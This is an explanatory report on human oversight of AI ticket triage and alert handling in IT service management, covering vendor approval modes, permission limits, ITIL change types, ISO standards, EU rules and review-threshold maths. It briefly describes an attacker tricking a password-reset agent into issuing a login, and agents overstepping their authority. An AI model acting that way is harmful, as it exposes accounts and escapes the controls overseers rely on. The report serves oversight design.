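# Human review of AI ticket triage and anomaly alerts in IT service management

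## IT tickets, alerts and the places where people review AI decisions

IT service management is the work of running and repairing the computer services an organisation depends on, such as email, logins and payment systems. When a user reports a fault or asks for something, staff track it in a record called a ticket until it is closed. Monitoring software produces alerts, which are automatic notices that a measured value or pattern looks abnormal. Triage means deciding what each ticket or alert is about, how urgent it is, who should handle it and whether to close it. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on software triage, going back to 2004, most of them attempts to automate some part of it.

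Many tickets and alerts concern an incident, which Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines as an unplanned interruption of an IT service or a drop in its quality. For example, a user who cannot log in has an incident. Service requests, such as a user asking for a second monitor, also get tickets but are rarely emergencies.

Some organisations do all this themselves, and others pay a managed service provider, a company that connects to its customers' systems and looks after their IT under contract. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) counts both helpdesks and remote monitoring as managed services. Because one provider has access to many clients, the government worries about a "one to many" impact when something goes wrong. It cites a May 2024 attack in which hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll after an incident involving a provider,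 putting the data of around 270,000 people at risk. The government's concern was intruders, but a faulty triage model that serves every customer could spread its errors in the same way.

### A ticket: a user cannot log in

The University of Central Florida's IT department publishes the incident policy its staff follow (UCF IT, 2016, revised 2018). Suppose a user there cannot log in. She calls the service desk, the main point of contact for users, and an agent opens a ticket in ServiceNow, the department's ticketing software. If the agent fixes the login during the call, the work is done in minutes. Otherwise the agent chooses a category, sets a priority and assigns the ticket to a team.

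Priority combines impact (how much of the organisation the fault affects) with urgency (how long the work can wait). Each priority has a service-level target, a time limit that the department has agreed with its users. At UCF, a fault that stops one person from working and has no workaround ranks High, and staff have one business day to resolve it. The same fault across a whole building ranks Critical, with a four-hour limit. Saint Louis University's *ITS Response Times Based On Prioritization* (2021) assigns Medium priority when one user cannot do a key part of the job, with a response in four hours and a resolution in three days. When a whole department is in that position, the priority is Emergency, with a response in 15 minutes and a resolution in two hours. The correct priority for a failed login therefore depends on the organisation, and a provider with twenty customers may need its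 staff and its AI to apply twenty different priority tables.

Users and staff also disagree about priority. The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix* gives the example of a customer who files a "high priority" request for a new laser mouse while the old one works fine. The university addresses this with a written policy, examples and training. Without such a policy, a model trained on old tickets will learn whichever opinion was recorded in the priority field.

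IT support has further levels behind the service desk. *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020) describes four at IBM, numbered L0 to L3. L0 verifies ownership, L1 helps with basic user errors, L2 has people who know the product well, and L3 deals with bugs and defects. If L1 cannot solve the problem, the customer moves to L2.

Finding the right team for a ticket is hard in a large organisation, where there may be hundreds or thousands to choose from. *TaDaa* (2022) describes this problem and presents a deep-learning tool that suggests a team, a person and similar old tickets. A ticket is misrouted when it goes to a team that is not responsible for it, and the recipient sends it back to the queue. According to Zhao and colleagues, reports can pass between people several times like this, and each transfer delays the fix.

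At UCF IT, the clock on a ticket pauses only while staff wait for the user, an outside vendor or confirmation that the fix worked. The technician has to ask the user for that confirmation, and may mark the ticket Resolved without it only after three failed attempts on separate business days. Once the ticket is marked Resolved, the user gets an email with the option to reopen it, and the software closes it after three days.

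### An alert: errors rise on a payment server

Suppose the owners of a server that handles card payments want 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days. This target is a service-level objective (SLO), and the 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to turn such a budget into alerts. One rule it recommends fires when, over both the past hour and the past five minutes, the service has used its budget at 14.4 times the rate that would exhaust it in exactly 30 days. That means an error rate of 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%, and an hour at that rate uses 2% of the 30-day budget. If one payment in ten suddenly starts to fail, the hourly average passes 1.44% in just under nine minutes.

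This alert is a page, an urgent message to the phone of the engineer on call for that shift. A slow problem that would use 10% of the budget in three days raises a ticket instead, which someone looks at the next working day.

Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The engineer acknowledges the page, works out how bad the problem is and brings in colleagues if necessary. One fault can trigger alerts from the database, the web server and the checkout page, so Google advises teams to group related alerts and lets the engineer silence duplicates. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) divides the response into four stages, with diagnosis and mitigation following detection and triage. For example, the engineer might find that a software update caused the errors and reverse it. Once the error rate falls and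 the alert clears, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened and how to prevent a repeat. Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the postmortem, and concluded that an engineer can handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift.

### The decisions that AI now takes

Software can propose or take decisions at almost every step on these two paths:

- Categorise: label the failed login as an account problem rather than a network fault.
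- Prioritise: rank it High, or rank the payment errors above a full disk on a test machine.
- Route: send it to the team that manages accounts.
- Merge duplicates: recognise that forty failed logins have one cause.
- Suppress: discard an alert as noise before anyone sees it.
- Close: end a ticket as solved or an alert as harmless.
- Carry out a fix: unlock the account, restart the server.

Three different technologies do this work. A classifier learns from old tickets and the labels that staff gave them, then predicts the label for a new one. *Classifying the Unstructured IT Service Desk Tickets Using Ensemble of Classifiers* (2021) covers standard statistical models for this and ways to combine their predictions by voting. Classifiers are attractive because they are fast, whereas sorting a ticket by hand delays every ticket behind it, as *AI-based Classification of Customer Support Tickets*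 (2024) points out. But a classifier can only pick from the labels it has seen, and it learns the mistakes in them.

An anomaly detector learns the normal range of a measurement and flags departures from it, whereas the payment rule above uses a fixed limit that an engineer set. In *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, Google's engineers report avoiding "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, because they want anything that wakes a person to be easy to understand. They make an exception for simple rules that catch unexpected changes in user traffic. That advice predates language models. *AlertGuardian* (2026), which Tencent sponsored, uses lightweight graph models to filter out noisy alerts and a language model to summarise the rest and refine the alert rules that generate the noise.

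A language-model agent reads the ticket or alert, looks up evidence such as logs and past cases, and decides what to do. Some agents can also carry out their decisions. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a shift in large cloud systems from manual triage towards agents that search for root causes and automate repairs. Other agents have much narrower permissions. One in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) had read-only access. It received security alerts, along with information about known threats and the importance of the affected machine, and answered "escalate" or "close" with a reason. The system logged every decision. Permissions matter a great deal for oversight because an agent with write access can break a customer's live system, which is more serious than a classifier putting the wrong label on a ticket.

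### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flagged or escalated as a real problem. A missed case is a real or urgent problem that the system closed, suppressed, ranked too low or never flagged. Take 1,000 invented alerts, of which 50 are real problems:

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 (false positives) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed cases) | 910 | 920 |
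| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of real cases that are flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when real problems are rare. The system classifies 950 alerts correctly, or 95%, but a system that dismissed every alert would score the same. Misrouting needs a separate count because an urgent, correctly flagged ticket can still go to the wrong team.

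Percentages are easier to judge alongside the counts behind them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports a test of a security agent on six synthetic alerts. A set of fixed rules reached a recall of 0.75 and the agent reached 1.0, both with perfect precision. With only six alerts in the test, the rules must have caught three of the four alerts they should have flagged, so the agent caught one more than the rules did.

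### Why missed cases stay hidden

An engineer who gets up at three in the morning for a false positive and finds nothing wrong will complain about it. Misrouting is usually noticed too, because the team that receives the ticket has no use for it and passes it on. But if the AI misses a case, there may be nobody to report the mistake.

Suppose the AI closes the login ticket as a duplicate of an outage that staff have already repaired. If the user reopens it within three days, the record shows the mistake. If she gives up, or calls again and gets a new ticket, the old one may be counted as a success. A wrong priority can be even harder to detect. Suppose her failed login was the first sign of a fault across a whole building, which UCF would rank Critical, but the AI ranks it Normal, with a target of three business days. Staff who fix it on the second day will be recorded as meeting the target,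 because the wrong priority also set the deadline.

Unlike a ticket, a suppressed alert has no user attached to it. Simple rules can suppress alerts without any AI. Google's engineers describe one that fires only when errors persist for ten minutes. A service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers it, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

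In practice, the provider can fill in only part of the table. Staff investigate the 80 flagged alerts and find that 40 were real, so calculating precision takes almost no extra work. The provider also knows that the system passed over 920 alerts, but not that ten of them were real, so it cannot calculate recall until someone reviews the unflagged alerts. Flagging everything would not solve the problem. Google's engineers warn that when pages come too often, people skim or ignore them, sometimes including real ones.

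### Three forms of oversight

Under approval before action, the AI proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. The service desk agent accepts or changes the suggested team, and the on-call engineer confirms the restart of the payment server. This can stop an error before it does any harm, but it adds a delay, which does the most damage when payments are failing. It also relies on the person checking the proposal. People tend to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, even when the available evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Administrators can often choose which actions need approval in the product's settings.

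In review after action, the AI acts first and a person can then see, correct or reverse the result. The three-day window for reopening a ticket works this way, with the user as the reviewer. Review after action suits steps that are easy to undo, such as sending a ticket to a team, but it is a poor fit for suppressing outage alerts because a later correction can't restore the hours the customer lost. It also does little good if nobody checks the log.

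An audit sample is a random selection of decisions that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. People check the sample to estimate the error rate among them. This directly prevents very few errors, because most of the wrong decisions will fall outside the sample.

A hypothetical provider, with invented figures, shows why that measurement matters. The provider receives 10,000 tickets a month from several customers. Its AI gives each answer a confidence score, which people often read as the probability that the answer is right. When the score is above a threshold, the AI acts without review. It triages 9,000 tickets this way, and people check the other 1,000.

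Suppose the reviewers correct 100 of their 1,000 tickets. That 10% error rate doesn't apply to all the AI's decisions, because reviewers see only the tickets with the lowest confidence scores. The other 9,000 scored high enough to skip review, but some may still be wrong. An error rate of 1% among them would mean 90 bad decisions a month, and 5% would mean 450. The 100 corrections are compatible with either number. To estimate the actual rate, the provider has to have people review a random sample of the 9,000.

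## Who approves what: product settings, service-management roles and legal duties

At the hypothetical provider, the AI handled 9,000 tickets a month alone because somebody had set a threshold and decided that nothing above it needed review. In a real organisation, that decision is made in a product's settings. The organisation's own rules for changing live systems, its contracts and sometimes the law limit what it can choose. The settings, rules and laws are all documented, so it is easy to check what a customer can switch on and what a regulator can demand. The documents don't show how many customers use a setting, or whether the person who clicks Approve has read the proposal.

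### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an AI agent for Azure, its cloud platform, that does part of the job of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the customer can choose Review mode or Autonomous mode. In Review mode, the agent investigates a problem, identifies a fix and waits for approval. In Microsoft's example, an app is slow because of high memory usage. The agent proposes a restart that may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and displays Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the app and reports afterwards. Only people with the Administrator role for the agent can approve its proposals. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair plan but cannot carry it out until a manager with that role agrees.

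The buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query external data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. The same presumably applies to changing tickets in a connected system, so Review mode may do little to control triage.

The defaults also require less human approval than they first appear to. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft stated that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval, and a new agent does start in Review mode. But under the later documentation, an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles a given type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode, as does a scheduled task. The agent's own setting applies only where no plan or task has one. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a customer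 who wants to follow that advice has to change the plan's default.

Permissions provide a second check. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and that commands that only read data need no approval. If the agent lacks permission to make a change, even in Autonomous mode, it asks an Administrator to lend theirs for that operation. The result includes the name of the person who agreed. A customer who gives the agent read-only rights therefore gets a human check on every infrastructure change.

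Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the triggers whose fixes they consistently approve to Autonomous. This is sensible, but a month is short. If a trigger fires ten times in that period and each fix has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is still a 35% chance that all ten are right (0.9¹⁰). The administrator might also have approved fixes without reading them.

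### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave its agent less freedom. Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate an incident and recommend a fix, but its AWS-supplied tools could not change a customer's systems, except to open tickets and support cases. On 25 August, AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or modify anything are off until the customer enables them, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026).

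Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature that week. He registered a role (AWS's term for a set of permissions) and then turned on agent actions. He deliberately broke a demonstration system, let the agent investigate and asked it to carry out its own repair plan. The first repair, restoring a rule that lets traffic reach a database, failed because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The second was to add a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked the button and the application recovered.

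According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the role sets the most the agent can ever do. Within that limit, each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. Even with approval, the agent can't perform some operations, such as deleting a database table, because AWS wants operators to delete resources themselves with their own credentials.

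These limits matter because the ready-made role is broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows almost every action on every resource, with exceptions mainly for services that manage accounts and identities. It is also unclear how much one click can approve. The sample button labels in AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the reference page for the data that records a decision, are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". "Approve Broader" suggests that an operator in a hurry can approve more than the single operation on the screen.

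AWS logs every approval under the name of the operator who gave it. The agent also records its reasoning and actions in a journal that it cannot edit afterwards. A reviewer can use these records to find out who approved a bad change.

Missed cases also depend on "skip skills", instructions that customers have been able to write since May 2026 to make the agent ignore certain investigations. A skipped incident stays visible, generates a notification and can go back into the queue with feedback. This is a good design for suppression because staff can later audit a sample of the skipped cases. AWS (2026) added quality tools, including human labelling and dashboards, and reviews of completed investigations followed in October. These are most useful for work the agent did, and the incidents it skipped are checked only if the customer decides to check them. AWS has since announced a successor,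 AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

### ServiceNow's service desk agents

ServiceNow makes the ticketing software that UCF and many other organisations use. In February 2026 it announced a Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist, an agent that works alongside service desk staff. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* lists its tasks as password resets and account unlocks, software installation, network problems and VPN access. The customer sets the thresholds at which the agent hands a case to a person, and the service desk manager can intervene at any time.

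If the agent hands over too many cases, ServiceNow's governance software flags the pattern and recommends improvements, such as a new help article. This helps cut the workload, but it would not catch an agent that wrongly closes tickets, because that agent hands over fewer cases.

While launching a product, ServiceNow claimed that its agents already handle more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests, 99% faster than a person would. TechTarget does not report how ServiceNow defines "handle", how many requests there were or how many employees came back with the same problem. A figure for one customer has similar gaps. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes ServiceNow's Paul Fipps as saying that an executive at Standard Chartered told him of a 77% deflection rate for employee requests. Deflection usually means the share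 of requests that never reach a member of staff, so it may count a user who gave up as a success.

Analysts were cautious about the product. Will McKeon-White of Forrester wanted to see whether the controls would stop the agent from improvising when its input was bad, and how well organisations could work out the thresholds on their own. Working out thresholds is the harder problem for a provider with twenty customers, because each customer may need different ones.

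The records for ServiceNow's other service-management agents are read-only by default, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*. To run the agents autonomously, an administrator has to duplicate the workflow and its agents, activate them and set the triggers. Administrators can also restrict an agent's privileges while it uses a tool. Interactive agents ask the user for help when they get stuck, while non-interactive ones display a message about the failure, according to ServiceNow's *Configure Now Assist AI agents*.

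The agents use their tools under the logged-in user's identity, which ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents as a way to keep actions traceable. An auditor would probably also need the agent's execution record of its tasks, messages and tool use to tell the user's own changes from the agent's.

In October 2026 ServiceNow added AI Passport, a signed digital credential that defines an agent's identity, the actions it can take, the systems it can use, and the person accountable for it. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration with a customer service agent that could refund less than $25. An $18 refund went through, but the system rejected a $40 one because it exceeded the threshold for human review. If an agent oversteps its authority, a ServiceNow customer can pause it, restrict it to approved tools or deactivate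 it, and later restore it with a recorded explanation.

Unlike a confidence threshold, the $25 limit also catches errors the model makes with high confidence, because a model that is 99% sure about a $40 refund still can't pay it. An IT provider could set similar limits on the number of users an action affects, or on any action that touches a payment system. But these limits only help if the agent has identified the problem correctly. If it mistakes a building-wide fault for one user's problem, its count of affected users will be too low to trigger the limit.

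### Should people approve actions or rules?

Vendors now argue that human oversight is a poor way to control AI agents. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have a person review critical decisions, but many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting. Fipps, of ServiceNow, says some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check.

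In December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued against relying on the agents alone. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he calculates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 loops (the exact figure is nearer 37%). This assumes that errors are independent and that any single one ruins the job. The calculation fits a long autonomous repair better than triage, because an agent that needs ten steps to rank a ticket would get all ten right 99% of the time at the same error rate.

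Garman introduced AWS Greenlight, which checks each action an agent tries to take against rules that the customer has approved. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains how it works. The agent starts with no access to any tool or network destination, and staff choose what to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs. Software then uses mathematical logic to check whether the rules conflict or can be bypassed. Before accepting a rule change, staff can see which past actions it would have blocked. The checks run outside the agent, so the agent cannot switch them off.

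This should work well for a rule such as "never restart a payment server without approval", because compliance is a matter of fact. But it can't establish that a ticket is urgent, and most triage errors break no rule. For example, if the rules let the agent set a ticket to Normal, it can give that priority to the first report of a building-wide fault without violating them.

Garman and Fipps both sell the alternative to human review. Greenlight, which Delta Air Lines helped AWS develop, still involves people, who approve the rules once before the software applies them thousands of times. According to MarketBeat, Delta's agents still operate with human supervision. Delta also built a switch that can block an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. However, requiring human approval guarantees only that somebody clicked, and measuring how many errors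 reviewers catch takes experiments.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments have approved rules in place of individual actions for decades. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on IT service management, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. ITIL 4, the edition of 2019, distinguishes three types:

- A standard change is low-risk, well understood and fully documented. The organisation authorises the procedure once, and staff then carry it out without asking again.
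- A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation. Who authorises it depends on the risk, so a team leader might approve a small change and a senior manager a large one.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage. The organisation speeds up the assessment and approval but does not drop them.

An AI that runs a fixed, tested script to unlock an account is making a standard change, because the organisation has already judged the procedure. The AI decides only when to run the script, and the authorisation should specify the conditions, such as a completed identity check. Agents that work out their own fix are harder to classify. Microsoft says the same symptom might lead its agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. Nobody can have documented and tested a repair that the agent has just devised, so it belongs with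 normal changes, or with emergency changes during an outage. Microsoft describes the sub-agents that act in Autonomous mode as "pre-approved", which stretches the definition of a standard change unless the customer has narrowed what those agents can do.

Correcting a ticket's category is not a change in this sense, because it doesn't alter the service. But switching on the triage model, changing its threshold or installing a new version can affect thousands of tickets at once, so an organisation that requires approval for a server restart should probably require it for these too.

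### Six actions and the people accountable for them

How much approval an action needs depends partly on whether staff can reverse it and how many people it affects if it is wrong. The table applies these two criteria to six common actions. The accountable person answers for the result, even if somebody else or an AI does the work. ITIL leaves these allocations to each organisation, and a hospital may well want stricter ones than a design studio.

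| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Reach of an error | Approval | Accountable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set category | Yes, by editing a field | One ticket, plus reports and future training data | AI acts; staff check an audit sample | Service desk manager |
| Route | Yes, but the lost time counts | One ticket and two teams | AI acts; the receiving team can send it back | Service desk manager |
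| Lower priority | The field, yes; the delay, no | One user, or everyone with the same fault | A person agrees first for High and Critical tickets; audit sample for the rest | Incident manager |
| Suppress alert | The alert, yes; the hours of outage, no | Everyone who uses the service | Service owner approves the rule in advance; audit sample of suppressed alerts | Service owner |
| Reset password | Partly; an intruder may already have used it | One account, or many systems if it belongs to an administrator | Standard change after an identity check; individual approval for administrator accounts | Identity and access manager |
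| Restart production server | No; it interrupts work in progress | Everyone who uses the service | On-call engineer agrees first, unless a tested procedure covers the case | Service owner |

Lowering a ticket's priority needs more control than setting its category, because it also pushes back the deadline and so hides the delay. Raising a priority needs less control than lowering it, since the worst result is usually that someone looks at a minor problem too soon. But if the AI raises every ticket's priority, the ranking stops being useful.

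Password resets are a popular task to automate because they are easy to repeat, and ServiceNow lists them among its specialist's tasks. The danger is that an attacker could persuade the agent that he is a locked-out employee and get a working login. A second reset would not delete anything he had already copied.

When a managed service provider applies one suppression rule to all its customers, each service owner sees only some of the rule's effects, so someone at the provider has to be accountable for shared rules.

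### Vendor, provider and customer

A decision may involve the vendor that makes the AI, the provider that runs it and the customer whose systems it affects. AWS publishes how it divides responsibility for DevOps Agent with its customers. AWS secures the data the agent retrieves, its built-in tools and the infrastructure it runs on. Customers manage who can use the agent, limit its permissions and make sure connected tools and data sources are trustworthy.

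This list covers security duties, and it doesn't make AWS responsible for a correct diagnosis. Slack's app listing, *AWS DevOps Agent*, warns that the agent's findings might be inaccurate or incomplete and tells users to verify them before acting. The provider and its customer therefore bear most of the loss from a wrong answer, and their contract has to divide it between them.

A reasonable contract would have the customer decide which services are critical, which priority table applies and which alerts the provider may suppress. The provider would configure the product accordingly, supply the reviewers, take the audit samples and report the results. The customer could then compare the reported error rates with its own complaints instead of relying on the provider's word.

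Product roles can override such an agreement. In Azure SRE Agent, only Administrators can approve an action. If the provider's staff hold all the Administrator roles, the customer has no veto in the software, even if the contract grants one. If only the customer's staff hold them, a repair needed overnight waits until one of them is available to approve it. The contract should name the people who hold the role and include a fallback for when they don't answer.

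### What the ISO standards require

Two international standards cover these responsibilities in general terms. Both are voluntary, although customers often ask for certificates. ISO/IEC 20000-1 (2018) covers service management. An organisation that follows it must record and classify incidents, prioritise them by impact and urgency, and have a documented procedure for major ones. It also remains accountable for its services when another party does part of the work. For certification purposes, a provider is therefore still responsible when a vendor's triage model ranks a ticket wrongly.

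ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of their AI systems and consider the effects on people. Its annex of controls includes monitoring AI systems in operation, recording event logs and allocating responsibilities among suppliers and customers. Neither standard specifies which ticket decisions need a person's approval, or what share of urgent tickets a model may miss. An auditor can confirm that a provider has a procedure and keeps records, but a certificate is weaker evidence that the procedure catches errors.

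### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" as an organisation that uses one. An IT service company that buys a triage product is normally a deployer.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A service desk agent who may click Approve but has no authority to refuse would not meet this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs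 under its control for at least six months.

Most ticket triage is probably not high-risk, because the Act classes systems by their use and Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, has no entry for ordinary IT support. The annex does include systems that classify emergency calls from the public, a very different kind of triage, and two other entries that are closer to IT ticket triage.

The first entry covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe these components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. The entry therefore probably doesn't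 cover an AI that filters alerts about a slow database, but it may cover one that can dismiss a data centre's fire alarms.

The second entry covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. Sending a ticket to the network team does neither. A tool that picks a technician based on how she has worked in the past is harder to classify, and a provider that uses one should get legal advice. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

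These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not apply to a triage system before 2 December 2027, even if it counts as high-risk.

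### Incident reporting deadlines

Other EU laws already apply, and a ticket with the wrong priority can lead a firm to breach them, whether or not an AI set the priority. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has covered banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must send its regulator a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

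Suppose a bank's payment service goes down for three hours and a fifth of the service's clients cannot pay. An incident is major if a critical service is down for more than two hours and more than 10% of its clients are affected. The first complaint arrives at nine on Monday morning. The AI ranks the ticket Normal, which would allow three business days at UCF, and a technician opens it on Wednesday. If the complaint made the bank aware of the incident, the bank's notification was due by nine on Tuesday morning.

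The bank has some room to argue, because if a firm recognises an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, the rules give the firm four hours from that point. This defence is weaker when the ticket described the failure from the start and nobody read it than when a small problem grew into a major one.

The NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555, covers many other important sectors, including managed service providers. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For managed service providers, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 counts a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as significant. One wrongly ranked ticket could therefore cause both the provider and its banking customer to report late. A monthly audit sample would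 find the mistake weeks too late, so a person needs to check low-ranked tickets about critical services the same day.

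## Confidence thresholds, rare events and the cost of review

People cannot check every ticket and alert, so the usual approach is to send them only the ones the AI is least sure about. The idea predates modern AI. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule, in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty c. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it has more than a 0.8 chance of being right. The fixed penalty does not account for reviewers missing errors, so a service desk needs a slightly longer rule.

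### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a ticket, L the cost of an uncorrected error, r the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one. Staff time is a convenient unit for both costs.

- Without a review, the expected cost is (1 − p)L.
- With a review, it is r + (1 − p)(1 − d)L, because the reviewer always spends the time and still misses some of the errors.

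Review pays when the second cost is lower than the first. That happens when r < (1 − p)dL, or

p < 1 − r/(dL)

Suppose a review takes 2 minutes and an uncorrected error wastes 60 minutes. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, r/(dL) is 2/42, and the threshold is 0.952. If they catch only 30%, r/(dL) is 2/18, and the threshold falls to 0.889.

The weaker reviewers therefore get fewer tickets, but the tickets that skip review are no safer than before. Without review, a ticket with p = 0.92 has an expected loss of 4.8 minutes. Review by the stronger team reduces this to 3.4 minutes, including the reviewer's time, while review by the weaker team raises it to 5.4. The provider with the weaker team is right to skip the review, but it now lets through tickets with up to an 11% chance of error, compared with 5% for the stronger team. A provider that assumes d = 0.7 without measuring it, when it is actually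 0.3, will do many reviews that take more time than they save.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they do this to 2% of correct answers, at the same cost L, the threshold for the stronger team drops from 0.952 to 0.926. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. They simulated reviewers for a model that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. The model alone was right 92.7% of the time. Reviewers with 95% accuracy raised this to 93.6%, but reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%.

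In practice r and d also depend on each other, because a reviewer who looks for longer finds more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory in which a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors in each extra minute. If 2 minutes catch 70%, then 4 minutes catch 91%. For a ticket with p = 0.9 and L = 60, the short review has a slightly lower expected total time. If L is 600, the long review cuts the expected total time from 20 minutes to about 9.

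Reviewers' beliefs about the AI's error rate also matter. Lijo had one AI model check financial briefs written by another. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This is weak evidence about people because the reviewer was an AI with explicit costs in its instructions.

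### Urgent tickets need their own L

A single value of L would treat a request for a new mouse like a failing payment server. With 2-minute reviews, the thresholds for three invented costs are:

| Cost of an uncorrected error | Threshold at d = 0.7 | Threshold at d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.714 | 0.333 |
| 60 minutes | 0.952 | 0.889 |
| 600 minutes | 0.995 | 0.989 |

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and also concludes that no single threshold suits every field.

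The provider doesn't know a ticket's true category when it picks the threshold. If the AI misclassifies a building-wide fault as one user's login problem, the ticket gets the threshold for login problems. L therefore has to account for every category the ticket might belong to. Suppose one in 50 of the tickets the AI wrongly ranks Normal is a building-wide fault that loses 6,000 minutes, and the others lose 60 minutes each. The average loss is then 179 minutes, which raises the threshold for ranking a ticket Normal from 0.952 to 0.984.

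The confidence threshold for review should also depend on which kind of error the AI might make. In the river study, a missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm cost three times as much. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs checking when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction of "too warm" needs checking only when that chance is above 33%. A service desk can likewise require more confidence to skip review when the AI lowers a ticket's priority than when it raises it.

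### Rare events

Most alerts are harmless, so even a good detector can raise more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a month and 50 are real problems. An AI with 95% recall flags about 47 of the 50. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless alerts. Only 47 of the 246 flagged alerts are real problems, a precision of about 19%.

The same detector would have 71% precision if 500 of the alerts were real problems. A vendor's precision figure from a test set with many real problems is therefore a poor guide to precision at a customer with few. With 50 real problems, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.5% for at least half the flags to be real.

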